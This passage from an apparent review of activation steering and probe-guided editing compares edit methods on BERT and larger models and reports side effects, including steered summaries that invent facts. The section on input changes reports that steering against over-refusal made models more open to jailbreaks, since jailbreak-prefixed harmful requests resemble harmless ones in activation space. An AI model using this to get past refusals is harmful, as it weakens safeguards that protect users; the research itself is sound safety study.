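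Because an edit can exploit peculiarities of the probe that guides it, Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes separately, on different sentences.

The researchers also had to deal with a correlation in their Wikipedia data. In test sentences where another noun stood just before the verb, that noun was plural after about 29% of plural subjects but only 14% of singular ones. A probe for whether one noun is singular or plural can therefore pick up some information from the other noun. If a validation probe did this, even a perfectly precise edit would appear to have side effects. The researchers balanced the validation probes' training data to remove the correlation. They left it in the data for the probes that guide the edits, because people who edit models usually can't remove such correlations.

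### Six edits to one verb

The test used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". All the edits change the activation at the blank. They target the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and should leave that of the distracting noun, "keys", unchanged. On unedited activations, the validation probes were right 99.4% of the time for the subject and 88.4% for the distracting noun.

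Three of the edits follow the gradient of a non-linear probe. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, adapted them from attacks that fool image classifiers with very small changes. Their main advantage is that they work with any probe that has a gradient. The simplest, FGSM, takes one step,

h' = h − ε·sign(∇L(g(h)))

where L is the probe's loss for the intended label, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. PGD takes 40 steps and never moves any entry by more than ε in total. AutoAttack combines several attacks with the same limit.

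The other three edits use linear classifiers. INLP trains a classifier for the property, deletes its direction from the activations, and repeats with new classifiers. RLACE looks for directions whose deletion leaves little information about the property for even the best linear classifier to use. AlterRep reuses INLP's classifiers but pushes the activation to the side of each classifier's boundary that matches the intended value. The table shows results for BERT's final layer, with each method at the strength that gave the highest reliability.

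| Edit | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear, switches the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | gradient, switches the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | gradient, switches the value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | gradient, switches the value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear, removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear, removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

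For FGSM, the harmonic mean is 2 × 0.892 × 0.399 ÷ (0.892 + 0.399), or 0.55. The edit usually gave the subject the intended grammatical number, but also moved the estimate for the distracting noun by an average of 60% of the largest possible change.

Part of this damage may come from the sign rule. If the gradient is (3, 0.03), FGSM moves both entries by ε, although the second hardly affects the probe. A plain gradient step would move the first entry a hundred times as far as the second. PGD also uses the sign rule. K-Steering and most of the other methods described earlier take plain gradient steps, so the low selectivity in the table may not apply to them.

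The low completeness of INLP and RLACE is also hard to interpret. After INLP, the validation probe still assigned an average probability of about 83% to whichever number it favored for the subject, singular or plural. A subject like "boy" is always singular or plural in English, so the probe's training data contained no activations like those a perfect removal would produce. Canby and colleagues suggest that this mismatch explains the low scores more than any flaw in the two methods. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP and has far higher reliability.

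All three gradient-based edits were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, but AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. PGD and FGSM achieved the best balance of completeness and selectivity at layer 4. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent number less linearly in its earlier layers. The final layer has to make number easy to read off linearly because the model computes its word scores from that layer.

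They checked the effect on BERT's choice of verb only in the final layer. Unedited, BERT chose the right form 98.6% of the time. At most strengths, AlterRep made it choose the wrong form almost every time, as an edit that switches the subject's number should. The gradient-based edits could do the same, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where selectivity was even lower. The gradient-based edits' lead in layers 1 to 9 was measured only with the validation probes, so it may not carry over to the words BERT predicts.

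The test covers one grammatical property and one possible side effect in BERT, a small model from 2018. The results show that an edit can succeed according to an independent probe and still disturb a neighbouring property, and that the best method can depend on the layer. They can't show whether the best method would also switch between linear and gradient-based edits in a large chat model, or at which layer. Khorasani and colleagues found the same ranking of AlterRep, PGD and FGSM at the last layer of Llama 3 8B, apart from a small difference between the two gradient methods. Comparable results from the middle layers of such a model would be more useful, because most steering happens there.

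### When the detector relies on something else

A gradient edit changes whatever its detector relies on. If a detector for gender also uses information about profession, following its gradient will change both. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use a correlated property even when the intended one allows perfect accuracy. Choosing a concept that is easy to detect therefore doesn't guarantee that the edit will change only that concept.

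Training a probe usually rewards a wide gap between the two groups as well as correct answers. Suppose an activation has two entries, the first for profession and the second for gender, and the training set consists of women at (1, 1) and (−1, 3) and men at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). Gender alone sorts them perfectly, so a probe with w = (0, 1) makes no mistakes, and its closest examples are 1 from the boundary. With w = (0.71, 0.71), however, all four examples are 1.41 from the boundary. When the examples can be separated perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty approaches the boundary with the widest gap if it trains for long enough, so here it ends up giving profession as much weight as gender.

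A gradient edit has the same slant. Moving the man's activation from (−1, −1) towards "woman" by a step of length 2 puts it at (0.41, 0.41), which reverses the sign of the profession entry as well as the gender entry.

Deleting the probe's direction can also introduce the gender bias it was meant to remove. The activations (1, 3) and (1, −3) belong to a woman and a man with the same profession. Deletion moves them to (−1, 1) and (2, −2). A classifier that used only the profession entry would have treated the two people alike before the edit, but would now assign them different professions.

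The proof assumes that the correlated property can also sort the examples closest to the correct boundary, as it can with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) here. It also assumes that the concept is perfectly separable, which Gao, Zhu and colleagues found to be common in large models.

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on classifiers built on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They trained one classifier to judge whether a sentence contradicts another without relying on negation words such as "never". Using INLP to remove information about negation should therefore have made no difference. Instead, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance unless negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the data given to INLP.

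Stopping INLP early could make a classifier more sensitive to the information being removed. In a test on artificial text, researchers used INLP to try to remove sentence-length information from a classifier that detects number words. When the classifier's accuracy first began to drop, changing the sentence length shifted its predictions by about 25 percentage points, more than before the edit.

These results also weaken Elazar and colleagues' test, which removes a property and checks whether the model's performance falls. Performance can fall because the edit damaged something else, so a drop doesn't prove the model was using the property.

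Kumar and colleagues tested only methods that remove a concept, and they conjecture that other edits based on probes fail in similar ways. Canby and colleagues object that critics have used the failures of removal to argue against all such edits, although switching a concept's value worked much better in their own tests. Both points can hold, because AlterRep was far more reliable than INLP, but its selectivity was still only 0.72 and its probes were trained on correlated data.

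A fairly simple check can look for the problem before editing. Kumar and colleagues measure a probe's accuracy on examples that break the correlation, then compare it with the accuracy of a probe trained on data without the correlation. If the first probe gets 60% of these examples right and the second 90%, the spuriousness score is 1 − 60/90, or 0.33. A score near 0 means the probe relies little on the correlated property. However, the check requires labels for that property, so it can't reveal a correlation that nobody has thought of.

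### Effects that point the wrong way

Recent tests on text-generating models have mostly used fixed steering vectors. Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that for some concepts these vectors stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt. How well steering worked depended more on the dataset than on the model.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured the effect of steering on individual questions as well as on average. They applied CAA to Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of two-option questions about personality, ethics and potentially dangerous behaviour. For each question, they measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. Steering raised this difference on average, but lowered it for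 about a third of the questions. The share of questions where it fell ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst, and 50% is what one would expect from a vector with no consistent effect.

The type of training prompt made little difference to these results. The researchers tried seven types, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a final answer. None was clearly best, even though vectors built from the same questions with different prompt types could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86.

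Steering worked better when the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions. Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). The steering vector is their average, (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), and the cosine similarity is only 0.32. The second vector is a poor match for both pairs, so its effect may well vary from question to question.

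Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the steering direction clearly separated activations with the behaviour from those without it. This need not conflict with Drechsel and Herbold's finding that the best detectors are often poor edits, because Braun and colleagues compared different behaviours using one method, while Drechsel and Herbold compared different methods on the same concepts. Good separation may suggest which behaviours a steering vector can change without showing that it is the best vector for changing them.

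Computing a new output gradient for each question would avoid most of these reversals. By the first-order rule, a small enough step along the gradient of the logit difference for a question raises that difference, unless the gradient is zero. The averaged gradients that Drechsel and Herbold tested don't guarantee this, and their effects varied widely across the 15 tasks. Even with a new gradient for each question, the guarantee covers only the logit difference, which may measure the behaviour poorly.

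### A concept or an answer letter?

Gao and colleagues showed what can happen when the score is a poor stand-in. They tested CAA vectors that followed an answer's old letter instead of its meaning, and they also tested a gradient-guided direction as a fixed edit. To compute this direction, they averaged the gradients of the differences between letter logits over the training questions and scaled the result to the length of the CAA vector.

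The averaged gradient pushed answers towards the old target letter even more strongly than CAA did, shifting the probability difference between the old target and source letters by 0.417, compared with 0.215 for CAA. The corresponding shifts towards the intended meaning work out at about −0.11 for the gradient and −0.02 for CAA, so the gradient edit moved answers away from that meaning on average.

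This is predictable when the gradients are of letter logits and each letter always has the same meaning. It doesn't show that gradients can't target a concept. Davaripour's shutdown system averaged its gradients over both orders of the answers, which should cancel much of any preference for one letter. Taking gradients of whole written answers, as Sankaranarayanan and colleagues do, would avoid letters altogether.

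Guidance from a detector didn't solve the problem either. Gao and colleagues tested an edit like ITI, which shifts only the attention heads whose probes are accurate. In the three models where the edit had worked on validation questions, its effect followed the old letter more than the meaning on average under all five reassignments.

The problem also depended on the model and the layer. A broader test also changed the order of the options and replaced the letters with other labels. In that test, CAA followed the meaning more than the label on Qwen2.5 7B, but followed the label on Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Across the four models, the letter effect exceeded the effect on meaning only in later layers. A vector measured before the model had processed the answer options had almost no letter effect (0.004, compared with 0.218). Deleting from the CAA vector the few directions that carried the letter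 effect removed it, but didn't make the edit follow the meaning any better.

Gao and colleagues also compared multiple-choice results with written answers, using published CAA vectors for Llama 2 7B and 13B. The refusal vector greatly raised the multiple-choice score but did not clearly increase written refusals. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but made written answers more sycophantic. The two tests applied the vectors at different strengths, which may explain part of the disagreement. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on a multiple-choice score alone as evidence that an edit has changed a model's behaviour.

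### Invented facts in summaries

Damage to longer text is easier to see in summaries, because readers can compare a summary with the original. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as the models summarised conversations, news and scientific papers. They tried to change the summaries' topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity, using only fixed difference-of-means vectors, each built from 100 pairs of texts.

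The vectors changed topic, sentiment and readability. Moderate strengths did little harm, but above about 2 the text deteriorated in two stages. First, the models invented facts that suited the edit. For example, a vector for positive sentiment led them to add happy events that weren't in the article. At higher strengths, they repeated words linked to the vector. Invented facts were more common with sentiment than with readability, and larger models deteriorated less. Perplexity might not reveal the first stage, since a false sentence can be fluent.

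Side effects on other properties were mostly small, and between two properties they could occur in only one direction. In Qwen3 32B, steering towards toxicity made summaries more negative, but steering towards negative sentiment didn't make them more toxic. Testing selectivity in only one direction could therefore miss a side effect.

Prompting for the property hardly affected quality. On news articles, the smallest Llama model's average sentiment rose from −0.08 to 0.27 with a prompt, to 0.20 with steering at strength 1, and to 0.79 with steering at strength 2. For larger models, prompting worked about as well as steering. Combining the two gave the strongest control and, at moderate steering strengths, the best balance between control and quality.

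The researchers also tried a simple detector as a gate. At each token, they measured how far the activation lay along the line from the average example without the property to the average example with it, and they didn't steer the token if its activation was already past the second average. This reduced the damage to the text but also weakened the control. They didn't compare the gate with a weaker ungated vector that gave the same control, so it is unclear whether the gate did more than reduce the total amount of steering. They also didn't test gradient-guided edits, so it is unknown whether those could reach the same sentiment with fewer invented facts.

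### Side effects that appear when the input changes

An edit may pass a test of selectivity on familiar inputs but fail on slightly different ones. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) calls selectivity "specificity" and divides it into three parts. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated skills survive the edit. Control specificity means that behaviour closely related to the target stays the same. Robust specificity means that this related behaviour stays the same even when the input changes.

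In one test, the edit had to make a model answer from the text it was given rather than from what it learned in training. For example, Arkansas won the 1994 college basketball championship. If the model is given a passage saying that Duke won and is asked who won that year, the edited model should answer "Duke". With no passage, or with an irrelevant one, such as a passage saying that Kentucky won in 1996, it should still answer "Arkansas".

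The table shows the percentage of answers that were right in this sense before and after steering with a difference-of-means vector. The training examples for the vector included questions without a passage, to preserve the model's use of its memory.

| Model | Passage contradicts memory | No passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
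| Llama 3.2 3B | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

After the edit, three of the models almost never gave the right answer when the passage was irrelevant, as the third column shows. The first two columns alone make the edit look effective and selective. Goyal and Daumé also tested four other methods, including probe directions and vectors trained by gradient descent. All five methods lowered accuracy with irrelevant passages on every model, by 10 to 25 percentage points.

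A likely reason is that the training examples never required the vector to distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones. Adding questions without a passage prevented unwanted changes only for such questions. The researchers could add irrelevant passages too, but the edit might then fail on another kind of input they left out.

They found the same pattern when they steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The edits mostly left refusals of plainly harmful requests intact, but made all four models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of safe replies to jailbreak prompts fell from 55% to between 25% and 36%, depending on the method. Harmful requests with a jailbreak prefix produced activations much closer to those for harmless requests than harmful requests without a prefix did. An edit that encourages the model to answer harmless requests would therefore affect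 the jailbreak prompts too.

This overlap could also cause errors in a gate or a gradient-based edit, because a detector that classifies the disguised request as harmless would allow the same push. But Goyal and Daumé tested only fixed vectors and fixed directions to delete. Gradient training produced some of these, but none of the edits computed a new gradient for each input.

Changes to the input can also undo the intended effect. Cui and colleagues brought back a behaviour while the edit to autoencoder features meant to suppress it was still active. Tests on new inputs should therefore measure the target behaviour again as well as the side effects. For a gated edit, they should also record how often the gate opens. If an irrelevant passage led to a wrong answer, this record would show whether the gate had applied the edit by mistake or the model had failed without it.
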